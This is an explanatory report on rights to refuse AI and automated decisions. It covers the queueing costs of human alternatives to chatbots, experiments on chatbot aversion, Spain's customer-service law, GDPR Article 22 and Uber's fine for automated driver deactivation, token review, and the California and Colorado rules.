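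Human underwriters did better partly by lending less. They approved smaller loans, demanded quicker repayment and, in Khoei's account, noticed layoffs in industries hit by the pandemic. They could also discount credit scores that looked too good because many borrowers had permission to postpone payments. A borrower who refused the software in 2020 might have avoided a loan she couldn't repay or been denied one she could have managed.

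Analysts can also interpret individual histories that a score handles badly. A bankruptcy stays on an American credit report for seven to ten years, but an analyst can see that someone's finances have since recovered. Such a history is probably the best reason for an applicant to want a human decision, though she has to persuade the analyst that she is an exception. If most people who ask for a human decision have poor prospects, lenders may come to treat the request as a warning, just as they can when an applicant doesn't disclose bank records. A lender could reduce this risk by mixing refusers' applications with those its software refers to analysts and not telling the analysts which is which.

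The lenders that used both methods responded to the pandemic by giving their underwriters only a slightly larger share of the work, because existing staff were near their limit and hiring and training others took time and money. A sudden rise in requests for a human would face the same constraints.

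## Waiting for a human in customer service

A lender with too few underwriters can respond by approving fewer loans. A call centre has less control over its workload, so if more customers ask for a person than its staff can handle, some callers wait on hold.

Customers who wait for a human are refusing to deal with software, so they are more like people who opt out of automated decisions than people who withhold data. But many chatbots only answer questions, such as how to reset a router, and make no decision about the customer unless they do something like turn down a refund. The main experiments used invented requests, so they show how people choose between a chatbot and a person when only their time is at stake.

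### Why a small team has long queues

Suppose one agent can handle 10 calls an hour, at an average of six minutes each, and 8 customers ring every hour. She is busy 80% of the time, so it might seem that nobody would wait long. But callers ring at random times, and some calls run on. When three people ring at once, two of them wait, and she can't use the quiet quarter of an hour she had earlier to catch up. The usual formula for a single agent is:

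average hours per caller = 1 ÷ (calls the agent can handle per hour − calls that arrive per hour)

In a simple queueing model, if one agent can handle 10 calls an hour and 8 people call, the average caller spends half an hour on the phone, 24 minutes on hold and six talking. With 9 callers an hour the average rises to an hour, with 9.5 it rises to two hours, and with 10 the queue keeps growing.

A larger team has shorter queues even if each agent is just as busy, because a caller waits only when every agent is on the phone. In every row of the table, the average call lasts six minutes and the agents are busy 80% of the time.

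| Agents sharing one queue | Calls per hour | Average time on hold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 24 minutes |
| 2 | 16 | 11 minutes |
| 5 | 40 | 3 minutes 20 seconds |
| 10 | 80 | 1 minute 14 seconds |
| 20 | 160 | 23 seconds |

With the same amount of work per agent, the wait can fall from four times the length of a call with one agent to about a fifth of a call with ten. A company that moves half its calls to a chatbot and lets half its agents go therefore makes the remaining callers wait longer, even though each agent is no busier than before.

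These figures apply when calls vary widely in length and nobody hangs up. If every call took exactly six minutes, callers would wait half as long for a lone agent. In practice, some callers hang up without getting help, which shortens the queue for the others.

One person's refusal also delays other callers more when the team is small. If a ninth caller an hour asks for the lone agent, the average time per caller rises from 30 minutes to 60, so one six-minute call delays the other eight callers by four hours in total. With ten agents, an 81st caller an hour delays the other 80 by about 11 minutes in total.

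### When software takes the easy calls

A chatbot usually takes the simplest cases, so the calls that reach people get longer on average. Suppose a company with 20 agents and 160 calls an hour, as in the last row of the table, introduces software that can handle 120 of those calls. The other 40 are harder and take seven minutes each instead of the old average of six.

| Situation | Calls per hour for people | Agents | Average time on hold |
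|---|---|---|---|
| Before the software | 160 | 20 | 23 seconds |
| After it, if calls still took six minutes | 40 | 5 | 3 minutes 20 seconds |
| After it, with seven-minute calls | 40 | 5 | 18 minutes |
| The company adds an agent | 40 | 6 | 2 minutes 30 seconds |
| 12 customers an hour refuse the software | 52 | 6 | 30 minutes |
| The company adds another agent | 52 | 7 | 3 minutes |

A manager who cuts staff in proportion to the number of calls would choose five agents. One extra minute per call then makes the wait more than five times as long. With six agents, the average wait falls to two and a half minutes. But if a tenth of the 120 customers whom the software could have helped ask for a person instead, their 12 calls add 68 minutes of work an hour, and the average wait rises to half an hour.

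Adding one agent solves the problem, and the company still employs 13 fewer people than before. So refusals don't have to cause long waits, but they will if a company staffs as though nobody will refuse. Bringing the wait back to 23 seconds would take nine agents, each handling fewer than six calls an hour instead of eight. Each call handled by a person costs more after automation than before, partly because the cases are harder and partly because a small team must spend more time idle to keep its queue short.

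The company could make up some of the loss by training its agents to do other work between calls, or by sharing a call centre with other companies. Radiologists in breast screening can already fit refusers' scans around their other work, because they can read them at any time that day, but a caller wants an answer while she is on the line.

### Choosing between a chatbot and a queue

How many customers refuse a chatbot depends on how well it works and how long they would wait for a person. *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service* (Kagan, Dada and Hathaway, 2025) surveyed 400 people about a recent contact with a chatbot or a live agent.

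| | Chatbot | Live agent |
|---|---|---|
| Waited less than a minute | 77–79% | 24–33% |
| Got the request resolved | 34–42% | 79–87% |
| Average satisfaction out of 5 | 2.2 | 3.1 |

The ranges come from two rounds of the survey. Respondents were not randomly assigned to a chatbot or a person, so the gap could partly reflect the kinds of request each received. If people took their simpler problems to chatbots, the chatbots were even further behind than the survey found. Chatbots have also improved a great deal since the survey, and many now resolve requests that older ones could not.

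Kagan and colleagues ran experiments to separate dislike of chatbots from dislike of their failures. American participants chose between two ways of getting a request resolved. In a typical choice, the first option was a live agent, with 20 seconds in line and 20 seconds of service. The second was a chatbot that started at once, took 20 seconds and solved the problem half the time. When it failed, the participant waited 20 seconds and spent another 20 with an agent. Both options took 40 seconds on average. Each person made 33 such choices, with different waits and success rates, and then had to sit through three of them before being paid.

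Many people chose the agent even when the chatbot was quicker on average. If the chatbot succeeded 75% of the time, for example, choosing it would take an average of 30 seconds, compared with 40 for the agent. When the chatbot was quicker, the share of people who picked it was 10 to 70 percentage points lower than it would have been if everyone had only wanted to save time.

Most of this reluctance had nothing to do with AI. In one version of the experiment, participants chose between two unnamed routes, and the second always had two stages, so there was no uncertainty. They picked the two-stage route in only about 4.4 of every 11 choices, but would have picked it in 5.5 if they had only wanted to save time. They picked it even less often when they might finish after one stage or need both. Kagan and colleagues call this "gatekeeper aversion", a dislike of having to get past one server to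 reach another. The journal version of the work, *Why Are Customers Averse to Service Chatbots?*, also names it as a key reason for the low use of chatbots.

Telling participants that the first server was a chatbot made a clear difference only when the waits were twice as long, when it lowered the share choosing the chatbot by up to 10 percentage points. When a chatbot and a person took the same time and worked equally well, 56 of 113 people picked the person, or about half. In a third experiment, research assistants played the live agents in a real chat, and the aversion to the chatbot was somewhat stronger. Experiments that rely on labels on a screen may therefore understate how much people prefer a person.

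Waiting 40 seconds for a fixed payment is very different from arguing with an airline about a cancelled flight. The agents in the experiment also solved every problem, while those in the survey solved about four in five. Even so, the results suggest that many people who ask for a person would accept software that solved their problem, and want to avoid explaining it twice. *Customer Service Operations* (2026) distinguishes "cold" transfers, after which the customer starts again with a person, from "warm" ones, which are smoother. Customers prefer warm transfers, but chatbots typically can't provide them. Cold transfers also take more of the agent's time, because she has to ask for details the customer has already typed.

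People who said they had used chatbots before chose them between 13% and 26% more often than people who hadn't. If the same is true outside the laboratory, the human queue contains both customers whose problems the software can't solve and customers with simple problems who have little experience with it. The second group would be easy to help in another way, such as by showing them how the software works, but an agent only finds out which group a caller belongs to by answering.

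### Persuading customers to try the software

Kagan and colleagues also tested two inexpensive ways to make people more willing to start with a chatbot. Showing participants the average total time for each route raised the share choosing the chatbot by up to 20 percentage points when waits were long, and by at most five when they were short. Having the chatbot tell participants when it couldn't solve a problem, instead of always offering a solution that might be wrong, raised that share by five to ten points when waits were short and had little effect when they were long.

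They used the results to estimate what a company could save on staff. The most effective single change they considered was to let customers the chatbot had failed wait 10% less for an agent than customers who went straight to one. At its best, this reduced staffing costs by 11.5% to 14.7%, because more people tried the chatbot first and some of them never needed an agent. Combining it with the two other changes saved up to 19.7%. The savings were largest at moderate waits. When agents answer almost at once, few people see a reason to try the chatbot, and when the queue is very long, most people try it even without these changes.

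The priority rule creates a two-tier service. Suppose half of the people in the human queue have come from the chatbot, and the average wait is 60 seconds. Those who used the chatbot wait about 57 seconds, while those who refused it wait about 63. Hardly anyone would notice six seconds, but even that difference is a penalty by the standard of the White House's Blueprint. A company could make the difference as large as it liked, and Kagan and colleagues note that strict priority would favour chatbot users by more than the cautious 10% they use.

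There is a reasonable case for giving priority to customers who tried the chatbot first, since they have already spent time on it without getting help and would otherwise wait longer in total than people who refused it. In the typical choice above, a customer the chatbot can't help spends 60 seconds in total, compared with 40 for one who goes straight to the agent. A 10% shorter wait saves the first customer only two seconds.

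### Spain's three-minute limit

Spain's Law 10/2025 limits how long companies can keep callers waiting for a person (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 2025). It also forbids companies to use answering machines or similar tools as their only form of customer service. A company that uses a chatbot or a recorded menu must let customers ask for a person from the main menu, at any point from the start of the contact. That person must answer in real time and say who they are.

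The law applies to companies of any size that supply water, gas, electricity, passenger transport, post, telecommunications or financial services, although financial and telecommunications companies follow their own sector's rules first. It also covers any other company selling to consumers that has at least 250 employees, annual turnover above €50 million or a balance sheet above €43 million. It came into force on 28 December 2025, and companies have until 28 December 2026 to comply, according to El Derecho's *Ley 10/2025 de atención a la clientela*. (The preamble gives them six months, but the binding provision says twelve.)

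Companies must ensure that 95% of requests to speak to a person are answered, "on average", in less than three minutes. This could mean that the average wait has to be below three minutes, which would let some callers wait much longer, or that 95% of callers have to get through within three minutes, which would require more staff. The table shows the results of the queueing formulas for six-minute calls.

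| Calls per hour | Agents needed for an average under 3 minutes | Agents needed to answer 95% within 3 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 3 |
| 80 | 10 | 12 |
| 160 | 18 | 20 |

On the stricter reading, a company with 160 calls an hour pays for 7.5 minutes of an agent's time per call, and one with 8 calls an hour pays for 22.5. A small bus company therefore pays about three times as much per call as a large electricity supplier. The law allows companies to use an outside call centre, so small ones can reduce the cost by sharing agents, provided the call centre puts all their calls in one queue.

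Several other provisions block tactics that could make people who refuse AI give up. A company may not end a call because the wait has been long. A call counts as answered only if the customer can explain the problem and ask for an operator, so a recorded greeting isn't enough. Customers who are 65 or over or have a disability must get priority on the phone. Giving priority to people who tried the chatbot first could have the opposite effect, because older customers may be among those least comfortable with it.

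Companies must measure their service every year, hire an outside auditor to check the figures and publish the results, although financial companies are exempt from this part. The first full year under the rules will be 2027. Researchers could then compare waits across companies that have automated to different degrees, but the comparison would be more useful if companies also had to publish how many customers asked for a person.

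The law gives customers a right to talk to a person, which is weaker than a right to have a person decide. A customer who dislikes an operator's answer can ask for a supervisor during the same call, and if none is free within three minutes, the company may call back later that working day. Staff must have suitable training, and the company must give specific reasons when it rejects a complaint. But a company would still meet the requirement to provide a person if its operator could only read out what the software decided.

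### What the European Union has proposed

EU consumer law stops companies from making a chatbot the only way to contact them, but it doesn't give customers in every sector the right to demand a person when they are dealing with a chatbot. The European Commission's review of consumer law identified this gap, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) reported that the Commission's 2025 consultation on a Digital Fairness Act listed customer service chatbots as a problem with digital contracts, alongside subscriptions that are hard to cancel.

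The opening summary of the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on 11 November, lists new rules on manipulative design, influencers, personalisation, addictive design, prices and fairness in contracts. It doesn't mention chatbots, though a right to reach a person would fit most naturally in the contract rules. Even if the final text includes that right, it will not help customers soon. The European Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions, and the rules would apply 12 months after the law came into force, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The Commission would be able to fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover for some widespread infringements.

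In July 2026, Wilson reported for the Irish radio station Newstalk (*EU gives consumers right to talk to human instead of AI chatbot*) that shoppers in Ireland would soon be able to ask for a person instead of a chatbot. The Department of Finance was putting the EU rules that create this right into Irish law. These are probably the EU's rules on financial services sold at a distance. If so, the right would cover banks and insurers but not every online shop.

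### Fees for refusing a smart meter

Spanish companies can't charge customers for reaching a person. A call can cost no more than a normal one, and the company may not earn money from the service, directly or indirectly. Customers still pay for it if the company raises its prices to cover the staff.

Electricity regulators in the United States have had to decide openly who should pay for a human alternative. A smart meter sends its readings automatically, but if a customer refuses one, someone has to visit to read the old kind. In 2012 the California Public Utilities Commission set fees for customers of the utility Pacific Gas and Electric who refused smart meters. They had to pay $75 at the start and $10 a month, or $10 and $5 on the low-income tariff. The commission set these amounts provisionally, before it had determined what the service cost. In 2014 it kept them but ended the monthly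 fee after three years, so refusing cost $435 in total, or $190 on the low-income tariff. The utility still had to read the meters after the monthly fee ended. Vermont's legislature barred utilities in 2012 from charging customers who refused a wireless meter.

Some customers who refused the new meters believed the radio signals harmed their health, and objected to paying to avoid them. Others pointed out that the ordinary bill had always covered a meter reader. The case for the fee was that customers who accepted the new meters should not have to pay for visits that only refusers needed.

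Meter reading also costs more per visit as fewer people need it, just as a small team of agents costs more per call. Suppose a meter reader costs $400 a day. If every house on the street has an old meter, she can read 400 a day, at $1 each. If only a few houses do, she spends the day driving between them and may read 40, at $10 each. A refuser who pays $10 covers the full cost of the visit, but $9 of it arises because the neighbours have switched. In customer service the effect runs the other way, because refusers' choices affect everyone else's queue.

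### Three ways to pay for the human alternative

The company in the earlier example had to add a seventh agent because 12 customers an hour refused its software. The agent costs $30 an hour, and the three ways of paying for this compare as follows.

| Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|
| The 12 customers who refuse | $2.50 per call |
| All 160 customers who call | 19 cents per call |
| The company | $30 of the $420 an hour it would otherwise save on staff, or 7% |

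Charging customers who refuse the chatbot puts the cost on the people who cause it and discourages customers from asking for a person on a whim. But the company can't easily identify those who refuse. Of the 52 callers an hour who reach an agent, 40 have a problem that the software couldn't solve, and it would be hard to justify charging them. If the company charges only people who skip the chatbot, customers will open it, type a few words and ask for an agent, which wastes their time and saves the company nothing. An electricity company avoids this problem because smart meters work in nearly every home and the company has a record of each refusal.

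A fee also falls hardest on people with little money and on those who refuse the software because they can't use it. Low-income rates like California's help the first group but not the second. Meta's fees for refusing tracking raised the same concern, though they replaced lost advertising revenue, while a fee for a human agent would cover wages.

Spreading the cost over all customers adds little to each bill as long as few people refuse. If 0.5% of electricity customers keep the old meter and each costs $10 a month to serve, the average bill goes up by five cents. If 20% did, it would go up by as much as $2, though each visit would probably cost less because the meter reader would have more houses on each street. But refusers pay almost nothing extra for refusing, and a utility that can add the cost to its bills has little reason to organise the visits efficiently.

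Making the company absorb the cost is fairest in one respect, since the company chose to automate and keeps the savings. It also gives the company a reason to improve its software, because each customer who is happy to use it saves an agent's time. But hiding the button that leads to a person saves just as much time, so the rule works only if a regulator also controls how customers reach one, as Spain does with its main-menu and three-minute rules. The company may not absorb the cost for long, because if all its competitors have to provide the same service, they can all raise their prices, with much the same result as spreading the cost over everyone. A company with foreign rivals exempt from the rule, or with long fixed-price contracts, would have to absorb more of it.

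A company that does none of these things makes its callers wait longer. If the company in the example doesn't hire the seventh agent, the average wait is 30 minutes instead of three. It saves $30 an hour in wages, and the 52 people who call in that hour spend nearly 24 more hours on hold in total. Forty of those callers didn't refuse the software but had a problem it couldn't solve, and they wait just as long as the 12 who refused it.

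## Legal rights to a human decision in Europe, California and Colorado

Spain's law guarantees callers a person to talk to, but that person may only be able to read out the software's decision. Other laws regulate the decision itself, so they come closest to a general right to opt out of AI decisions. There is little evidence yet about how people use these laws. California's and Colorado's new rules take effect on 1 January 2027, and the largest European fine over automated decisions concerns drivers who had no chance to refuse such decisions.

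### Refusing first or appealing afterwards

A law can let people opt out of a software decision in advance or appeal it to a person afterwards. Suppose a lender receives 10,000 applications and its software would reject 3,000 of them. If 5% of applicants opt out, staff have to decide 500 applications, and if those applicants are typical, the software would have approved 350 of them. If applicants can only appeal, and 10% of those rejected do, staff review 300 applications, all of which the software rejected.

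Appeals direct staff time to the people who need it most. But a reviewer who hears an appeal usually knows what the software decided, which may sway her, while one who handles the case of someone who opted out can start afresh. An applicant who appeals also has to live with the first decision until someone reviews it, and by then the flat or the job may have gone to somebody else.

To refuse an automated decision in advance, an applicant has to know that software will make it and guess whether a person would treat her better. To appeal, she only has to know that the decision went against her and that software was involved, though she may need more persistence.

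### What Article 22 covers

Rijo traces Europe's limits on automated decisions to a 1978 French law, which barred courts from relying solely on automated processing for decisions that assessed a person's behaviour. A 1995 EU directive extended the idea, which later became Article 22 of the GDPR.

Article 22 of the GDPR applies to decisions about a person that are based solely on automated processing and have a legal or similarly significant effect on that person. Cancelling a contract or refusing a social benefit has a legal effect. The GDPR's examples of similarly significant effects are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment with no human involvement. Choosing which advert someone sees usually doesn't qualify.

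Companies and public bodies may still let software decide alone in three situations:

- The decision is necessary for a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it.
- The person has given explicit consent, which makes this route an opt-in.

When the decision is based on a contract or consent, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. If a law authorises the decision, that law must contain suitable safeguards. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity, need explicit consent or a substantial public interest.

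Article 22 thus combines the two designs. By default, software may not decide alone, and where an exception allows it to, the person can usually appeal. The article is narrower than the right to object to the use of one's data, because it covers only the decision.

### A ban or a right that people must use

Article 22 gives people a "right not to be subject to" such decisions. This could mean that each person has to invoke the right, or that organisations may not make these decisions unless an exception applies. EU data protection authorities read it as a prohibition in their joint 2017 guidelines on the GDPR, and the Court of Justice took the same view in its SCHUFA ruling on credit scores.

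A prohibition on automated decisions protects people who do nothing, whereas a right that they must invoke leaves them with the automated decision. Similarly, Meta used the posts of users who did not object to its AI training. According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026), a survey by the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), found that almost 40% of people in the Netherlands did not know they could ask for a human to step in. If the right had to be invoked, those people could not use it, and many of those who knew about it would probably not get round to it.

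In November 2025 the European Commission proposed turning Article 22 of the GDPR from an individual right into a list of conditions under which organisations may let software decide. The change would also let organisations rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. It is part of a package that would make AI training easier.

That last change would move European law from a ban with exceptions towards a system of appeals. At present, someone can argue that automation is not "necessary" for a contract if a clerk could do the same job. A clerk could do nearly any such job, so a strict reading leaves the exception very small. Under the Commission's text, that argument would fail. A lender could automate every decision without asking for consent, although applicants could still demand that a human review the decision afterwards.

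The proposal has met resistance. In *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed an early compromise text from the Council because it appeared to have dropped the changes to Article 22's structure. In June a joint draft from two European Parliament committees also largely preserved the existing safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* summarizes the Council's final position on AI training, cookies and the definition of personal data but mentions no change to Article 22. The Council and the Parliament can't negotiate the final text until the Parliament has agreed its own position. In November the French human rights league LDH signed a coalition's appeal, *Un an plus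 tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs* (2026), urging lawmakers not to sacrifice citizens' rights for simplification.

The United Kingdom, which kept the GDPR when it left the EU, has already loosened its version. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D on 5 February 2026. British organisations no longer need a contract, a specific law or explicit consent before software makes a significant decision alone, unless the decision uses sensitive data. They must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention, but people generally can't insist that a human make the decision from the start.

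### The drivers Uber's software cut off

The Dutch data protection authority (AP)'s fine of €824,990,000 on Uber shows what the stricter European reading requires. In 2020 LDH complained to the French data protection authority on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. The AP took over the case because Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam, and it announced the fine on 21 August 2026.

*Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, published by the European Data Protection Board, reports the AP's findings on events between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software monitored drivers' behavior and customer ratings. It temporarily deactivated a driver's account for suspected fraud or low ratings, and permanently deactivated it if the ratings stayed low. Even a temporary block counted as a significant effect because the driver could not take rides through Uber, and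 lost that income, until Uber restored the account.

The AP found that Uber had broken the ban on fully automated decisions and had not told drivers enough about them. *Automated decisions* (2026), by the French authority CNIL, attributes the first finding to the "complete absence of human intervention". The AP's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that "a computer should not make decisions on its own" when the consequences are major, and that a human should have looked at these decisions first.

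Uber disputes this, according to Sterling's Reuters report, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Uber had suspended some drivers for apparent fraud, such as taking detours to inflate fares or accepting trips they didn't intend to complete. It said these suspensions were usually brief and never became permanent without human review. It also denied ever automating permanent deactivations for low ratings, and pointed out that drivers could dispute a suspension.

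The two sides dispute the facts only about permanent deactivations. Uber defends the fraud suspensions by saying that a person reviewed the case before the block became permanent and that the driver could challenge it. That amounts to an appeal, which would have been a good defence under the British rules. But if Article 22 is read as a ban, a later review doesn't make the first decision a human one, and an organisation can rely on an appeal only if one of the exceptions allowed it to automate the decision.

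Uber also called the fine disproportionate, because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. If the number was similar in each of the five years, Uber deactivated about 630 drivers for low ratings, and the fine comes to €1.3 million per driver. But that count excludes drivers suspended on suspicion of fraud, and the AP based the fine on turnover, not the number of drivers. Uber's worldwide turnover was about €44.5 billion in 2025. The legal maximum is 4% of that, or €1.78 billion, so the fine was a little under half the maximum.

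Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling. Close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced by May 2026 had been annulled in court or were still under challenge, according to an analysis cited by PPC Land. The AP says Uber has stopped the violations. None of the fine goes to the drivers, but PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped them obtain their data, is preparing a class action for compensation.

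### Token review

Uber's case was fairly simple because the AP found no human involvement. It would have been harder if Uber had paid someone to approve each suspension. Under the EU authorities' guidelines, human involvement must be more than "a token review", so a person who approves everything the software proposes doesn't take the decision out of Article 22.

Software can make a decision even when a person takes part in it. Suppose a company's software flags 500 drivers a day for taking detours, and one employee has to confirm each flag. In an eight-hour day, she has about 58 seconds per driver. For one driver, her screen shows a name and a fraud score of 0.93. She can't see that a bridge was closed that evening, so she clicks "confirm".

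A real review, in which she looked at the map, read the driver's explanation and checked his earlier trips, might take ten minutes. At that rate, 500 flags would take 83 hours, which is the work of more than ten people. Token review is tempting because it costs about a tenth as much, and an organisation chart would show a human reviewer either way.

The AP has tried to define the difference in guidance, which it put out for consultation in March 2025 and published in final form that July. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, reviewers have to consider all the relevant factors, including ones that the algorithm didn't take into account. The closed bridge would be one such factor. In the draft, the AP argued that reviewers also need real authority to overrule the software and must use it when the case calls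 for it.

*Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* (Hennis, 2026), a training firm's commentary on the Uber case, proposes practical checks on human review. A reviewer should see why the software flagged this person, have the time and authority to disagree, and reach a different outcome often enough to prove that she can. The last check is the easiest to measure but also the easiest to misread. If the software is right 99% of the time, a careful reviewer will overrule it about once in 100 cases, and a lazy one may do so just as often by clicking the wrong button.

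A company could test its reviewers better by slipping, for example, 50 cases that it knows to be wrong into their normal work and counting how many they catch. A reviewer who catches 40 is useful, while one who catches only two adds little. Regulators could ask for the results, and would learn more from them than from a written procedure.

### California's opt-out, and how a business can avoid it

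California's default is the opposite of Europe's. Its rules, which apply from 1 January 2027, let a business use software to make a significant decision about someone unless that person opts out. The California Privacy Protection Agency, which issued the rules, calls this software "automated decisionmaking technology". Significant decisions concern lending and other financial services, housing, education, work or healthcare, but not advertising. The state's privacy law doesn't bind public agencies, so the rules would not have helped the people in Colorado who couldn't verify their identity for unemployment benefits. The law also exempts data covered by federal financial privacy law, so the rules won't apply to many loan applications.

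Software falls under the rules only if it replaces human decision-making or substantially replaces it. A business escapes them if a human reviewer passes all three parts of a test:

- She knows how to interpret the software's output and use it to make the decision.
- She reviews and analyses the output along with any other relevant information.
- She has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

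The employee with 58 seconds per driver would fail the second part of the test, and probably the third. The test resembles the Dutch guidance, but an organisation that fails it in California has to give notice and offer a choice, whereas one that falls short in the EU has broken the law unless one of the exceptions applies.

The notice must come before the business uses the software. It must explain the purpose of using the software and how it works, including which kinds of personal information affect the output. It must also describe the alternative process for people who opt out. This unusual duty helps people choose. An applicant who reads that the alternative is an interview in three weeks can weigh that against getting the software's answer today, whereas the women in the British breast screening trial had to decide without figures on how refusing AI might affect their result. The business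 may not retaliate against people who opt out. But the rules don't require the human process to be as quick or as accurate as the software, so a business could meet the duty by honestly describing a poor alternative, which could deter almost everyone from opting out.

The opt-out has wide exceptions. A business doesn't have to offer it if people can appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. The reviewer has to meet much the same standard as in the three-part test, and the person appealing must be able to submit supporting information. Some decisions about hiring, admission to education, and allocating work and pay are also exempt, provided the business uses the software only for that purpose and the software works for it and doesn't discriminate unlawfully.

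Most businesses that have to choose will probably prefer appeals. In the lender example, appeals meant 300 reviews instead of 500, and the lender kept the software's assessment of all 10,000 applicants. Appeals also don't require staff to build a second process for deciding cases from scratch. California's "right to opt out" may in practice be mainly a right to appeal, and businesses will keep the opt-out where they expect few people to use it.

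The rules would treat a system like Uber's very differently than Article 22 does. Suspending or dismissing a worker, including an independent contractor, is a significant decision, and the exceptions for hiring and for allocating work don't cover it. A ride-hailing company would have to offer drivers either an opt-out in advance or an appeal afterwards. If it chose appeals, its software could keep blocking drivers without human involvement, and blocked drivers would lose income until someone reviewed their cases.

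### What the notice and opt-out rules will cost

California estimated that the notice and opt-out provisions would cost businesses about $0.8 billion in the first year. The rules on automated decisions are part of a larger package that also covers cybersecurity audits and risk assessments, so cost estimates for the whole package are higher.

An estimate of this kind covers compliance costs, such as writing notices and processing requests. It leaves out the wages of the people who make the decisions when someone opts out, which could be the larger cost for a business where many people do. The total depends heavily on how many people will opt out, which nobody knows. Suppose Californian businesses make 50 million covered decisions a year and staff cost $40 an hour.

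| Share who opt out | Staff time per decision | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 30 minutes | $5 million |
| 5% | 30 minutes | $50 million |
| 5% | 2 hours | $200 million |
| 20% | 2 hours | $800 million |

The omitted cost makes little difference in the first row, but in the last row it is as large as the state's whole estimate. The estimate also can't include what businesses lose or gain when a person decides worse or better than the software.

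The California Chamber of Commerce, the state's main business lobby, objected that the agency had understated the costs of the package and overstated its benefits. The Chamber has a motive to overestimate the costs because its members would pay them, while the agency has a motive to underestimate them because it is defending its own rules. The criticism is fair in that the agency's estimate omits the cost of the human alternative. It applies less to the final rules than to the first draft, because the agency removed targeted advertising and businesses that find the opt-out too expensive can offer appeals instead.

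### Colorado's appeal

Colorado passed the first broad American state law on AI decisions in 2024. It let people appeal an adverse decision, with human review if technically feasible. Businesses objected to the law as a whole, and legislators postponed it, then replaced it in 2026 with SB 26-189.

The new law keeps the right to appeal but offers no opt-out. A business must tell people that it is using the technology, and someone who gets an adverse outcome can ask for an explanation, correct wrong data and request a meaningful human review. The business has to provide the review only to the extent commercially reasonable. That limit could weaken the right when people need it most, because a business that rejects thousands of people by mistake will also receive the most appeals and have the strongest argument that reviewing them all isn't commercially reasonable.

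Colorado's law is broader than California's in that it applies when software materially influences a decision, even if a person makes it. A business therefore can't avoid the law by adding a reviewer, and it would not have to prove that the review was genuine until someone appealed.

Since 2023, an older Colorado law, the state's privacy act, has let consumers opt out of profiling that leads to significant decisions. Under the state's rules, a business may turn down the request if a person is meaningfully involved. The act doesn't cover people as employees or job applicants. Colorado therefore offers an opt-out for some consumer decisions and an appeal for a wider range of decisions.

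| Law | Before the decision | After the decision |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 22 | Software may not decide alone, with exceptions for contracts, laws and explicit consent | Human review if the contract or consent exception applies |
| UK, Articles 22A–22D | Software may decide alone, with tighter limits for sensitive data | Human review on request |
| California, from 2027 | People can opt out, unless an exception applies | Human review if the business offers it in place of the opt-out |
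| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Notice, but no opt-out | Human review of adverse outcomes, as far as commercially reasonable |

### Should people have a right to a human?

People can support such a right even if they don't think humans decide more accurately than software. One argument is that somebody should be answerable for a decision that changes a person's life, which Rijo gives as the purpose of Article 22. Another is that unusual cases need someone who can depart from the rule. For example, the hospital patient whose records the software had mixed up with her dog's needed a doctor with the authority to ignore the software. People may also want to explain themselves to someone who can understand, whatever the result.

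The legal scholar Aziz Huq examined these arguments in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), mostly for decisions by the state, and found no general justification for the right. Human decisions can also be biased and hard to explain, and an agency can give people reasons or let them take part without having a human make the decision. He concluded tentatively that a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" would have a better basis.

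Calibration means that predicted risks match what happens, but it isn't enough by itself. Software that gave everyone the average risk would be perfectly calibrated and useless for telling people apart. Software could also be calibrated overall but wrong about a minority, so a right to calibrated software would require testing each group separately, which is harder when members of the group have withheld their data. An individual can't tell from her own rejection whether the software is calibrated, so a regulator or auditor would have to enforce the right for her.

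In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies and compared what they asked of people with the evidence on what people can do. People tend to defer to software when they should not and struggle to judge when it is wrong. When they do overrule it, they often make the result less accurate or less fair. Green argued that oversight rules therefore give false comfort, because an agency can adopt a bad system, assign an employee to oversee it and blame her when it fails.

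Green wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that any human oversight works, and submit both to public review. His evidence is strongest against laws that a token reviewer can satisfy. It applies less to people who opt out in advance, because a reviewer who never sees the software's answer can't defer to it, though she can still make her own mistakes.

How much a review helps depends on whether the reviewer can tell wrong decisions from right ones, and on which cases reach her. Suppose software rejects 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly. Of the cases she reviews, the reviewer reverses 60% of the wrong rejections, but also 10% of the right ones. Suppose also that she reviews only appeals, and that half of the wrongly rejected people appeal, as do a tenth of the others.

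| | Cases reviewed | Wrong rejections left | Wrong approvals added | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Review of every rejection | 1,000 | 40 | 90 | 130 |
| Review of appeals | 140 | 70 | 9 | 79 |

Reviewing every rejection increases the number of mistakes, as Green's evidence would suggest, because the reviewer can wrongly overturn so many correct rejections. Reviewing only appeals takes a seventh of the work and reduces the number of mistakes, because people who appeal are more likely to have been wrongly rejected. This advantage would disappear if wrongly rejected people were no more likely to appeal than correctly rejected people.

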